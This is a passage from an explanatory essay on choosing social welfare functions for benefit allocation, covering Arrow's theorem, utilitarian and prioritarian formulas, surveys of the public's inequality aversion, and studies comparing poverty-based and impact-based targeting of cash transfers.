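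A capitalist democracy makes social choices mainly by voting or through the market, wrote the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Arrow looked for a general method of turning individual rankings into a social one, and proved that none can meet a short list of mild conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five:

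- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking agrees.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

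With more than two options, no method satisfies all five.

Programmers can break the independence condition without noticing, even when they have scores instead of rankings. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two people and three options, x, y and z, where the scores are costs and lower is better. Option x costs the two people 2 and 4, y costs them 4 and 2, and z costs them 3 each. To make costs comparable across people, an engineer might divide each person's costs by the gap between their highest and lowest, then add the results for each option. Both gaps are 2, so x and y tie. If the costs of z then change to 1 and 8, the gaps become 3 and 6, and x wins with a total of 1.33 against 1.67 for y, although nothing about x or y has changed. In a benefits system, a proposal that nobody intends to adopt could decide which of the others is chosen.

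Arrow used only rankings because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Using only rankings is reasonable for elections, where ballots show little else. But a ministry may know that one family cannot afford heating and another owns two houses, and ignoring this would be odd. Blackorby and Bossert argue that richer information about people's wellbeing offers the most promising escape from Arrow's result.

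### What comparisons make possible

In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include comparisons between people. Even limited comparisons are enough to avoid the impossibility, and different kinds of comparison justify different formulas. The table combines results from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* and from Hall and colleagues.

| What the ministry can compare | A formula it can then use |
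|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Worst-off first |
| The size of different people's gains and losses | Plain sum |
| Who is above or below a fixed line | Number of people below the line |
| Levels and gains, measured from a true zero | A sum with extra weight on low scores |
| Only each person's own gains over a benchmark | Product of the gains |

The poverty rate belongs in the third row. A ministry has to know who is below the poverty line to count poor people, but it doesn't have to know how a gain to one person compares with a gain to another.

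A formula with extra weight on low scores needs a true zero, because adding the same amount to everyone's score can change the result. Suppose the formula adds up the square roots of people's scores. Two people would score 0 and 9 under an uneven policy, and 2 and 3 under a more equal one. The more equal policy wins by 3.15 to 3.00. If the survey had numbered the same answers from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the uneven policy would win by 4.16 to 3.73. A plain sum of the scores ranks the two policies the same way on both scales.

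Unlike the sum, the product ranks policies the same way even if one person uses the scale more freely. If that doubles all of the person's gains, the product for every policy doubles too. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which rescaling one player's payoffs changes a measure of efficiency based on the sum, but not one based on the product. However, the product doesn't fully satisfy independence, because the choice of benchmark can affect how any two policies compare.

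The ministry needs a common unit to take the plain sum of people's utilities. To find one, Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a change that adds the same amount to everyone's utility, whatever they already have. If utility is logarithmic, a 10% rise in consumption adds about 0.095 to everyone's utility, rich or poor. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies on a common unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must maximise the sum. They do not claim that the unit measures what people feel. A 10% rise might delight one person and leave another indifferent, so the ministry is making its own judgement when it treats the rise as the same gain for both.

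Satisfaction scores have no such unit. Layard and Oparina (2026) argue in *What is the public's social welfare function?* that the scores must be substantially comparable across people, because otherwise they would not correlate with people's circumstances and behaviour. This argument gives stronger support for comparing large groups than for ranking individual claimants.

### Four formulas compared

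Write u for a person's wellbeing, on a scale where 0 is a true zero. The four formulas most often proposed are:

- the plain sum, Σ u
- the isoelastic sum, Σ u^(1−α) / (1−α), where α is 0 or more but not 1
- the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's u together and takes its name from the mathematician John Nash
- worst-off first, which scores a policy by the lowest u

The last is often linked with the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied it to goods such as income and opportunities rather than to welfare.

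In this invented example, a ministry chooses between four policies that affect three people. The highest figure in each column is in bold.

| Policy | Wellbeing of the three people | Plain sum | Isoelastic sum, α = 0.5 | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10 | **19** | 13.98 | 80 | 1 |
| B | 2, 7, 9 | 18 | **14.12** | 126 | 2 |
| C | 3, 6, 8 | 17 | 14.02 | **144** | 3 |
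| D | 4, 5, 5 | 14 | 12.94 | 100 | **4** |

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) explains that all four formulas belong to one family. When α is 0, the isoelastic sum is the plain sum. When α is 1, the sum of logarithms replaces it and ranks policies in the same order as the product. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches worst-off first.

The parameter α sets how much the value society places on a gain in wellbeing falls as the recipient's wellbeing rises. A small gain to someone with wellbeing u has a weight proportional to u^(−α). A small gain to someone at 2 counts twice as much as the same gain to someone at 8 when α is 0.5, four times as much when α is 1, and 16 times as much when α is 2.

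Each formula can give very bad results. The plain sum ignores how wellbeing is distributed, so helping a desperate person can count the same as helping a comfortable one. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) maximises the plain sum in a model where aid raises each person's welfare by a fixed amount, up to a ceiling. Two people well below the ceiling gain equally, so the sum gives the ministry no reason to help the poorer one first.

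If one person scores zero, the product of everyone's scores is zero. Scores of 0, 10 and 10 multiply to 0, while scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 multiply to 0.001, so a system maximising the product would choose to make all three people miserable. In Layard and Oparina's survey of UK adults, 3% rated their lives at 0. The national product would therefore be zero under every policy that left anyone at 0.

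Multiplying people's gains over a benchmark avoids this problem only if every policy benefits everybody. A programme that rations places leaves most applicants with no gain, so the product is always zero. This method also gives no priority to people who start badly off, because a move from 2 to 3 counts the same as a move from 8 to 9.

Worst-off first ranks policies only by the score of the worst-off person. It would favour a policy that took three points from each of a million people to raise the lowest score from 1.0 to 1.1, as long as nobody else fell below 1.1. A single mistaken record can also determine the whole policy. If nothing can help the worst-off person, all policies tie, although a common extension, leximin, then compares the second-lowest scores, and so on.

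Chen and Hooker describe a compromise that gives priority to everyone within a set distance of the lowest score and otherwise adds up wellbeing. The ministry may find this distance easier to explain to the public than α. But the formula counts everyone in the priority group as having the lowest score, so it doesn't count an improvement for any of them except the worst off.

If a ministry instead minimised inequality directly, it could choose a policy that leaves everyone worse off. Hall and colleagues illustrate this with two policies, one that gives two people losses of 1 and 2, and another that gives them losses of 3 each. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, favours the second policy, although it is worse for both people.

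The choice of formula can determine whether an algorithm's predictions matter. In Chen and Hooker's example of mortgage lending, a model predicts each applicant's probability p of repaying a loan of size d, and the applicant's expected benefit is p × d. To maximise the sum of these benefits, the bank lends first to those most likely to repay. Maximising their product is equivalent to maximising the sum of log p + log d across all applicants. The bank cannot change log p, so the best allocation ignores the predictions and divides the money equally, up to the amount each person requested. Worst-off first gives the largest loans to the people least likely to repay, because they need more money to reach the same expected benefit, provided that no one's loan is limited by the amount they requested.

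Chen and Hooker tested the formulas on German credit records, using 800 people to train the model and 200 as applicants. Under the sum, older applicants received a larger share of what they had asked for than younger ones. The product narrowed the difference, but the bank approved a smaller share of the requests overall.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the plain sum in 1955. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Harsanyi rejected Arrow's view that comparisons of utility are meaningless, and applied to society the rules that economists use for rational choice under risk. The argument has three premises:

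- Each person values a gamble at its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- Society values gambles in the same way.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society.

Harsanyi proved that society must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. If it also treats everyone alike, the weights are equal.

A coin toss illustrates the argument. Suppose heads gives Ana a utility of 10 and Ben 0, and tails does the reverse. Each has an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain 5 each. The two options must therefore be equally good for society. The social value of the toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, and those outcomes are equally good if Ana and Ben are treated alike. So 10 for one and 0 for the other must be exactly as good as 5 for each, and inequality of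 utility does not matter in itself.

One objection to adding up welfare across people is that it treats tossing a coin for a scarce place and giving the place to Ana as equally good. Many people think the toss is fairer, even though somebody will miss out either way.

Sen's more basic objection was that Harsanyi's "utility" may not measure welfare. Economists infer it from the gambles people accept, so it mixes how well off people are with how cautious they are. Suppose everyone chooses between gambles by the average square root of their wellbeing, which makes them cautious. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ministry should then add up those square roots, which gives more weight to gains for people with low wellbeing. A ministry could therefore accept all three premises and still reject the plain sum of life satisfaction.

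Caradonna and Raines partly defend Harsanyi. They show that when people follow expected utility and their preferences are varied enough, requiring a common unit leaves very few options. The planner must add up Harsanyi's utilities, perhaps after rescaling them, multiply them as Nash did, or use a simple combination of these. This answers the charge that expected utility is an arbitrary choice, but it leaves both the sum and the product available and does not show that either measures how well people's lives go.

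### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians accept that only welfare matters but think a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed this view most fully as a method for assessing policy. Prioritarians see nothing good in making rich people worse off if it helps nobody, whereas someone who values equality for its own sake may think it is an improvement in at least one respect.

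In *Welfare-Consequentialism and Social Policy*, Semple illustrates how prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism with three castaways who must decide where to camp. Their lifetime welfare would be 8, 3 and 2 on the beach, and 3, 4 and 4 on a plateau. The beach has the higher sum, 13 to 11, but some prioritarian formulas favour the plateau. Isoelastic formulas do so when α is above 1. The camps tie when α is exactly 1, because the formula then ranks them by the product of the three welfare levels, which is 48 for both. A mild prioritarian with an α of 0.5 would still choose the beach.

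Utilitarians object that prioritarians sometimes choose a smaller benefit over a larger one, even after fully accounting for how much each person gains. The objection has some force when only one person is involved. Suppose a treatment would leave a patient's wellbeing at 0 or 9 with equal probability, and doing nothing would leave it at 4. Expected wellbeing is 4.5 with the treatment and 4 without it. But a ministry that ranks options by the expected square root of wellbeing would score the treatment at 1.5 and doing nothing at 2, so it would withhold the treatment. Nobody else is affected, so it is hard to see what the ministry would protect by refusing. Prioritarians can avoid this by taking the square root of expected wellbeing instead of the square root of each outcome, but then they give no priority to patients for whom the treatment turns out badly.

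### The utility monster

Robert Nozick imagined a creature that gets far more utility from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. Maximising total utility would require society to give this "utility monster" everything. If that seems plainly wrong, morality must involve more than maximising the total.

A real ministry would face a utility monster only if someone's gains stayed large however much they already had and the measure had no ceiling. Life satisfaction is scored from 0 to 10, so nobody can gain more than 10 WELLBYs a year. Using the same logarithmic curve for everyone's consumption also rules out a utility monster. One could appear if designers estimated a separate curve for each person and set no limits, but it would probably be someone whose response to money the software had greatly overestimated.

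Sen described the more realistic danger in 1973, the year before Nozick's example appeared. In his example, a disabled person gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. If both have logarithmic utility, dividing £30,000 to maximise their total utility gives the disabled person £10,000 and the other person £20,000. The disabled person receives less money and also gets less utility from each pound. Sen thought fairness required giving the disabled person the larger share. A ministry that tailors benefits to predicted gains should look for this pattern, which could affect many people.

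### Two reasons for favouring the poor

A ministry can have two reasons for giving a pound to a poor person instead of a rich one. First, the pound does more for the poor person's wellbeing, which η describes. Second, society may care more about a given gain in wellbeing when the recipient's wellbeing is low, which α describes. A utilitarian accepts only the first reason, while a prioritarian accepts both.

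The two parameters apply at different stages. The ministry uses η to convert money into wellbeing, then α to weigh the wellbeing. If u(c) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consumption c, the social value of an extra pound to them is

u′(c) × u(c)^(−α).

A ministry double counts if it applies η to effects already measured as wellbeing. Suppose a trial finds that a £1,000 grant raises life satisfaction by 0.20 points for people on a quarter of the median income and by 0.05 points for people on the median. This fourfold difference already reflects the fact that an extra pound does less for richer people. An analyst who also applied the Treasury's income weight of 6.1 would value the poorer group's benefit at 24 times the other's. The correct ratio is 4 if α is 0, or about 4.5 if α is 0.48 and the two groups start with satisfaction scores of 6 and 7.5.

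The error is harder to spot when it lies in the estimate of η itself. An estimate based on happiness surveys should reflect no view about who deserves priority, but one inferred from the tax system may also reflect Parliament's concern for people who are badly off. If the ministry then added α, it would count that concern twice.

Combining α with log consumption creates another problem, because the zero point of log consumption depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose two people consume £10,000 and £40,000, and α is 1. If the software records consumption in pounds, a gain in log consumption for the poorer person counts 1.15 times as much as the same gain for the richer one. If it records consumption in thousands of pounds, the poorer person's gain counts 1.60 times as much. Designers therefore have to decide what level of consumption counts as zero wellbeing before they use α.

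### Asking the public about α

To find out what α the British public would choose, Layard and Oparina had the polling company YouGov survey 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction and saw how people in the UK usually answer. They then judged how valuable it is to help someone improve their life satisfaction by one point from different starting points. The step from 2 to 3 was fixed at 100, and respondents used a dial to give each higher step a value from 0 to 100. The researchers started at 2 because few people score lower, which makes such lives harder to imagine.

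| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median value | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

These values fit an α of 0.48, which is close to adding up the square roots of people's scores. On this scale, moving 1,000 people from 2 to 3 is worth 100,000 and moving 1,500 people from 8 to 9 is worth 75,000, whereas a simple count of WELLBYs would rank the second policy higher.

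The estimate falls to 0.39 if the calculation includes the step that the researchers fixed, and to 0.42 if it includes the 353 answers of zero that they left out. It rises to 0.62 if they use averages instead of medians. α was also lower among respondents who rated their own lives at 10 (0.14) than among those who rated theirs at 2 or below (0.53).

More seriously, many respondents did not understand the task. The value of α was 0.61 among the 27% who said the question made complete sense, but −0.10 among the 21% who said it made no sense at all, who therefore gave no priority to people with low satisfaction. Layard and Oparina conclude that the estimate of 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality, because people who struggled with the question tended to give every step the same value.

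That is plausible, but a convinced utilitarian would also give equal values, and might well say the question made no sense because, to them, every point counts the same. The survey cannot distinguish these people from those who were confused. Excluding everyone who struggled would also give more influence to educated respondents, who found the question clearer.

The survey also contains no evidence about steps below 2, where the formula's weights are largest. With an α of 0.48, raising someone from 0 to 1 counts about three times as much as raising them from 2 to 3. A ministry that used the formula for people below 2 would be relying on the shape of the curve rather than on evidence of the public's views.

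A different method produced much stronger aversion to inequality. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, gave 300 UK adults descriptions of five lives, which participants typically rated at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Acting as policymakers, participants chose between a policy that gave everyone a middling life and one that gave some people a better life and others a worse one. The policy would affect them too, but they did not know which life they would get. If they refused the unequal policy, the researchers lowered the risk of the worse life, from one in two to as little as one in a million.

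The median participant treated a step down as 2.2 times as important as a step up in gambles over their own life, and 6.1 times as important in gambles over society. About 87% of participants were averse to inequality, and their aversion was not clearly related to their politics.

Each gamble compares neighbouring lives, so the aversion compounds up the scale. With a median of 4.0 across the gambles that did not involve death, a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times a rise from 8 to 10. Layard and Oparina compared the two studies by setting the rise from 2 to 4 at 100. The rise from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their survey, but about 2 to 12 in the gambles, depending on how one combines the answers. The range from the gambles corresponds to an α of roughly 1.8 to 3.5 in the isoelastic formula. The castaways would camp on the beach if they used the survey's weights, but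 on the plateau if they used those from the gambles.

Part of the difference may arise because people tend to act as if tiny probabilities were larger than they are, which makes them look more averse to bad outcomes. Cooper and colleagues calculated the level of satisfaction that, if everyone in the UK had it, would be as good as the actual spread, which averaged 7.45. Their four versions gave levels between 0.46 and 1.76 points below that average. A typical correction for small probabilities reduced the gap to between 0.30 and 0.74 points, though nobody has tested that correction for probabilities as low as one in a million.

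Studies of income show a similar pattern. When researchers ask directly about taking money from one person to give to another, estimates of aversion usually lie between 0.1 and 0.5. When they ask people to choose between whole societies, estimates range from 1 to more than 3. The estimates seem to depend at least as much on the method as on the public's views.

Layard and Oparina acknowledge that even a perfect survey could not prove that an α is morally right. Indifference to people in misery would not be right even if most people felt it. But a ministry has to use some value, and the default of 0 is also an ethical choice, which the surveys give little reason to think the public shares. A sensible use of this evidence is to run the allocation with α at 0, 0.5 and 2. If the same programme comes first each time, the disagreement over α does not matter for that decision. Otherwise, officials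 should show ministers who gains and who loses as α changes, instead of hiding the choice in a setting.

### Who counts

A social welfare function must also specify whose welfare counts. The Green Book counts UK residents, and this restriction can matter more than the choice of α. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth about 27 times as much to someone who lives on $3 a day as to someone who lives on $30,000 a year. If a rich country's ministry counted everyone in the world equally, its software would send almost the entire budget abroad.

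Utilitarians who accept national budgets usually say that welfare is highest when each government looks after its own people, because it knows them best. This is a good reason for Britain not to run France's benefits system, but it is less convincing where a government is too poor to help its citizens. Semple notes that policymakers must also decide how to count the unborn and non-human animals.

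*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out that maximising total wellbeing also maximises the average when the population is fixed. The two objectives can favour different policies when a policy affects how many people live. Suppose a country has 100 people, each with a wellbeing of 7, and a child allowance leads to the birth of 10 more, each with a wellbeing of 6. The total rises from 700 to 760, but the average falls from 7 to about 6.9.

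A problem with maximising average wellbeing is that the score improves whenever someone with below-average wellbeing dies. Maximising the total leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: it can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, better-off one. For example, 100 million people at 0.1 have a total wellbeing of 10 million, while a million people at 8 have a total of 8 million.

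The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise called critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing before adding up. With a critical level of 5, the million people score 3 million and the 100 million score −490 million, so the formula avoids the repugnant conclusion. But adding ten people at 4 lowers the score by 10, while adding one person at 0 lowers it by only 5. Adding one person in complete misery therefore scores better than adding ten whose lives are modestly good.

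Few benefits systems aim to change the population, but any system that chooses between cash and health care affects who survives. Its designers must therefore decide which wellbeing score is no better than being dead. The small British survey that the Treasury considered put this score at about 2, but participants in the study by Cooper and colleagues were very reluctant to risk death even at that level.

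The standard formula fails for consumption because, when η is 1.3, it gives everyone a negative utility, so removing a person from the sum raises the total. The death of someone who consumes £20,000 a year would raise the total by more than doubling the consumption of five such people would. Designers can prevent this by adding a constant to each person's utility so that a life worth living counts as positive, but choosing its size means judging how much a life is worth compared with money.

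## Comparing what the three goals would choose

A ministry can find out how much its choice of goal matters by comparing who would get the money under each goal with the same budget. Sometimes the recipients are nearly the same. How much they overlap depends mostly on whether the same help benefits everyone equally.

### Five people and eighty cents

In this invented example, Asha lives on $1.00 a day, Bilal on $1.50, Chen on $2.00, Dina on $2.30 and Emil on $6.00. The poverty line is $2.15. The ministry knows what everyone consumes and has $0.80 a day to give away.

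To minimise the poverty rate, the system lifts Chen and Bilal to the poverty line, which costs $0.15 and $0.65 and uses up the $0.80 budget. Asha gets nothing. To maximise economic welfare, measured by summed log consumption, the system first gives Asha $0.50 to bring her level with Bilal, then splits the remaining $0.30 equally between them. Both end up on $1.65, and Asha, Bilal and Chen all remain poor. Minimising the squared poverty gap leads to the same choice.

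| Use of the $0.80 | People still poor | Total shortfall left | Squared gap left | Gain in summed log consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift Bilal and Chen to the line | 1 | $1.15 | 0.057 | 0.43 |
| Raise Asha and Bilal to $1.65 | 3 | $1.15 | 0.023 | 0.60 |
| Give everything to Asha | 3 | $1.15 | 0.025 | 0.59 |
| Give everyone $0.16 | 2 | $1.48 | 0.053 | 0.42 |

The top three plans leave the same poverty gap but differ in welfare. Lifting Bilal and Chen achieves 27% less welfare than the best plan. Giving everything to Asha achieves only about 1% less, so a very simple rule would do almost as well here.

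Equal payments leave fewer people poor than the welfare-maximising plan, even though a fifth of the money goes to Emil, because they happen to put Chen one cent above the line. A minister who saw only the poverty rate might conclude that equal payments were better for the poor, but Asha would be far worse off under them.

### When the same money does different things

So far, every dollar has raised the recipient's consumption by a dollar. Now suppose the ministry can fund only one of three options, which all cost the same. A grant to Asha would raise her consumption by $0.40 a day. A grant to Dina would raise hers by $1.20 a day, because she runs a market stall and would spend the money on stock. Emil is depressed, and the money would buy him a course of therapy.

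| | Grant to Asha | Grant to Dina | Therapy for Emil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in daily consumption | $0.40 | $1.20 | 0 |
| Gain in economic welfare, η = 1 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Gain in economic welfare, η = 2 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Fall in total shortfall | $0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in life satisfaction (points) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

With logarithmic utility (η = 1), Dina's larger gain outweighs Asha's greater need. At η = 2, where the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption rises, Asha ranks first. She also ranks first on the poverty gap and the squared gap, however much Dina would gain, because Dina already lives above the poverty line. On the poverty rate, all three options score zero, since Asha would still be poor after the grant. Emil, the richest of the five, ranks first on total happiness.

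Deprivation targeting helps those who would be worst off without help, which here means Asha. Impact targeting helps those whose outcomes would improve most with help, which means Dina if the outcome is consumption and Emil if it is life satisfaction. Maximising welfare requires both kinds of information, because the value of a grant depends on how well off a person would be without it and how much it would improve their outcome.

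Most real programmes use deprivation targeting, which is a safe shortcut to maximising welfare if a programme's effects are about the same for everybody or larger for the poor. That has to be tested empirically, and the results of two large studies of cash transfers seem at first to conflict.

### Where poverty and welfare agree

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* compares the two goals directly in its 34 countries. For each country, the researchers took the budget needed to cut the poverty rate to 1% with transfers that minimise the poverty gap. They then allocated the same budget to maximise average log consumption instead. Minimising the gap produced only 1% less welfare.

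The paper describes this 1% both as a share of the gain in average log consumption and as a share of its level, which are different quantities. If average log consumption is 1.5 when the unit is a dollar a day, 1% of the level is 0.015, about what would be lost if everyone consumed 1.5% less. If the transfers had raised the average by 0.30, that 0.015 would be 5% of the gain. Either loss is small compared with the 27% in the five-person example, although that loss came from minimising the rate rather than the gap.

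The two goals lead to the same choice because the government cannot see consumption. Suppose that 60% of families with thatched roofs live on $1.50 a day per person and the other 40% on $2.50. Among families with tin roofs, 10% live on $1.50 and 90% on $4.00. An extra cent per person reduces the average shortfall by 0.6 cents in the thatched group and by 0.1 cents in the tin group. The gain in log consumption from a small payment is proportional to 1 divided by consumption, and that ratio averages 0.56 in the thatched group and 0.29 in the tin group. Both goals put families with thatched roofs first because the families most likely to be poor are also those to whom an extra cent is likely to be worth most.

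The poverty and welfare goals would conflict if the ministry had data that identified families living just above the poverty line. A family known to be on $2.20 would count for zero in the poverty gap calculation and 0.45 in the welfare calculation, well above the average family with a tin roof. The household surveys do not seem to contain such data. So the two goals agree partly because the information is poor, and a ministry with much better data would have to think harder about which one it wanted.

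Even with today's data, the two goals divide the money differently. In Togo, the researchers found that maximising welfare led to more large transfers, including some of over $2.15 a day. A programme designed to minimise poverty would never pay that much, because $2.15 is enough to bring anyone to the line. Modest programmes there lost 20% or less of their money to leakage, meaning payments that did not reduce the poverty gap, and this share rose as the target became more ambitious. That money is wasted if the goal is to reduce the poverty gap, but most of it still does some good when measured by log consumption, because a family that gets too much, or gets money by mistake, is usually not rich.

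### Where the poorest gain less

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) asked whether cash helps the worst-off people most. They studied a programme in western Kenya run by GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded. Their working paper of the same title (2022) describes the design in full.

The trial randomly assigned 653 villages to receive the programme or not. Households were eligible if they had a thatched roof, as 35% to 40% did. In the chosen villages, each eligible household received about $1,000 in three instalments over eight months, regardless of household size. That was three quarters of an average household's annual spending. The researchers had data on 4,749 eligible households from surveys conducted between 9 and 31 months after the programme's start date.

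They then predicted how much each household would consume per person without the grant, and how much the grant would raise the household's total consumption. They based both predictions on 16 facts of the kind a proxy means test uses, such as household size, livestock and whether the respondent was a widow. For the second prediction they used a causal forest, a kind of random forest whose trees separate households with large effects from households with small ones. They trained the models on four fifths of the households and made predictions for the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until every household had a prediction. They repeated the whole procedure 150 times with different splits.

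Finally, they marked the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption and the half with the largest predicted gains. A model's most extreme predictions tend to be exaggerated, so they described each half using the actual consumption of its households without grants and the actual difference between its households with and without grants.

| | Poorest half | Most-helped half |
|---|---|---|
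| Yearly consumption per person without the grant | $503 | $911 |
| Effect of the grant on the household's yearly consumption | $247 | $405 |
| People in the household | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Households headed by a woman | 43% | 20% |

Only 26% of the households in the poorest half were also in the most-helped half, compared with roughly 50% if need and impact had been unrelated. The poorest half lived on about $1.38 a day per person and the most-helped half on about $2.50, so a ministry that minimised poverty at a line of $2.15 would pass over many of the households that the cash helped most. The dollar figures are adjusted for differences in prices between countries.

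Household size explains a lot of this, and was the best predictor of both need and impact. Larger households may have someone to spare for a risky but profitable venture. Households in the most-helped half were also more likely to have been refused a loan in the past year, which suggests that they had uses for money but could not borrow it. The poorest half included many widows and elderly people living in small households. Every household got the same sum, so small households got more per person. Dividing the effects by household size gives a gain of roughly $83 per person in the poorest half and $67 in the most-helped half. The total gain is still larger in the most-helped half because it has twice as many people, but the table does not show that poor individuals gained little from the grants.

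The difference in effects is also uncertain. The researchers estimate that the most-helped half gained $159 more, but their preferred 95% confidence interval runs from $31 less to $268 more. For assets and income, the differences were $34 and $15, and the variation in effects was not statistically distinguishable from chance. On an index of food security, which covered skipped meals and going to bed hungry, the poorest half benefited as much as the households that the model expected to benefit most. A ministry concerned with hunger could therefore keep targeting the poorest households in these villages and lose little or nothing.

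### What a planner would choose in Kenya

Neither half is the best group to help if the aim is welfare. The researchers imagined a planner who can give the grant to half of the households and picks those where it adds most to the sum of everyone's utility. The table uses figures from the published version of the study to show how many households from each group the planner would include.

| Planner's η | Share of the poorest half chosen | Share of the most-helped half chosen |
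|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 100% |
| 1 | 43% | 78% |
| 2 | 53% | 68% |
| 4 | 64% | 59% |

Even at an η of 4, far above the values that governments use, the planner leaves out over a third of the poorest half. These figures probably understate the case for including the poorest households. Some predicted consumption values were below zero, where the utility formula does not work, so the researchers added a constant to all of them to raise the lowest to $200 a year. This makes the poorest households look less poor relative to the rest.

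For their main results, Haushofer and colleagues used another utility curve that can handle negative numbers. With moderate curvature, where a person would value an even chance of $0 or $100 at about $49, the planner chose 54% of the poorest half and 68% of the most-helped half. With very strong curvature, where the same gamble is worth only $33, the planner chose 96% of the poorest half and 29% of the most-helped half. They conclude that targeting on deprivation alone is unattractive by standard welfare criteria unless the planner is extremely redistributive.

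This conclusion changed less between versions of the study than some of the numbers behind it. The planner with very strong curvature chose only 36% of the poorest half in the 2022 working paper, but 96% in the published version. Anyone who cites the study to argue that even a very egalitarian government should pass over the poorest is relying on the superseded result.

The most useful finding for a ministry may be that the planner's mixed group combines low consumption with large gains. With moderate curvature, the households the planner chose would have consumed about $550 per person without the grant, only slightly more than the poorest half. Yet the grant raised their consumption by about $430, at least as much as in the most-helped half. Dividing the gain by consumption gives a rough estimate of the gain in log utility, which is 0.49 for the poorest half, 0.44 for the most-helped half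 and 0.78 for the mixed group. By this measure, helping only the poorest is slightly better than helping only those who gain most, and a rule that considers both is much better than either.

Finding that group requires a suitable method. When Haushofer and colleagues used ordinary regression instead of the causal forest, it predicted that the households it chose would gain $816 a year, but they gained $354. A ministry that trusted the regression would have wrongly believed it had found people who were both very poor and extraordinarily good at using cash.

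Impact targeting also raises a moral problem. Widows made up 36% of the poorest half at the start of the study but 12% of the half that gained most. If people gain less from a grant because others won't trade with them or lend to them, a system that targets impact will add to their disadvantages. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that a government could give such groups longer or different support while sending one-off grants to households that can use them well. That only helps if the other support exists, which an algorithm that controls a single programme cannot ensure.

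### Why the two studies differ

The study of 34 countries assumes that a dollar given to anyone raises their consumption by a dollar, so it needs no estimates of effects. Households then differ only in need, and both goals direct money to the neediest. In the five-person example, this is like giving Asha and Dina the same $0.40. Asha would gain more utility at any η above 0, and her $0.40 would also reduce the poverty gap more. The Kenyan study measures effects and finds that they vary enough between households to change which should come first.

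The programmes also differ. The 34-country study is about regular payments that top up a family's daily consumption, which a family short of food will mostly spend on food. GiveDirectly paid a large sum once, which a household could invest in a business or livestock. Returns on investment plausibly vary more between households than the benefit of a daily top-up does, so a ministry should be careful about applying the Kenyan result to a monthly allowance.

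The studies also compare different groups of people. Everyone in the Kenyan sample had already passed a test of poverty, and the most-helped half consumed only 1.8 times as much per person as the poorest half. At η = 1, an effect 1.6 times as large nearly offsets that difference. Across a whole country, a civil servant in the capital may consume 20 times as much as a farm labourer, so the grant's effect on the civil servant would have to be 20 times as large to compensate. The evidence is therefore consistent with a rule that uses need to exclude people who are clearly not poor, then chooses among the rest by both need and impact.

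It is less clear how common the Kenyan pattern is. Haushofer and colleagues cite a study of a cash programme in Niger that found no trade-off between need and impact. They also cite research in Malawi, where village chiefs tended to give subsidised farm supplies to households that could use them productively, while a proxy means test would have sent more to the poorest. The 34-country study suggests combining the two approaches in future, since some families could leave poverty for good after one large payment while others need support every year.

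### Cash or therapy

Emil was rich, but several charities provide therapy to poor people. The choice is then between giving cash and giving therapy to people in similar circumstances. Cash will do better on any poverty measure based on consumption, unless therapy also helps people earn more. Whether cash or therapy does more for happiness depends on the evidence.

Cash makes people happier. A 2022 meta-analysis by Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen pooled 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries, covering about 117,000 people. After an average of about two years, recipients scored roughly 0.1 standard deviations better on measures of wellbeing and mental health. If answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of about 2 points, this is a gain of 0.2 points. Larger transfers had larger effects.

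The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that ranks charities by the WELLBYs they produce per dollar, compared StrongMinds, which treats depression with group therapy in Uganda and Zambia, with GiveDirectly, which gives people cash. In early 2023 it estimated that a dollar given to StrongMinds did about nine times as much good as a dollar given to GiveDirectly. GiveWell, a much larger charity evaluator, reviewed the same evidence that year and estimated 2.3 times.

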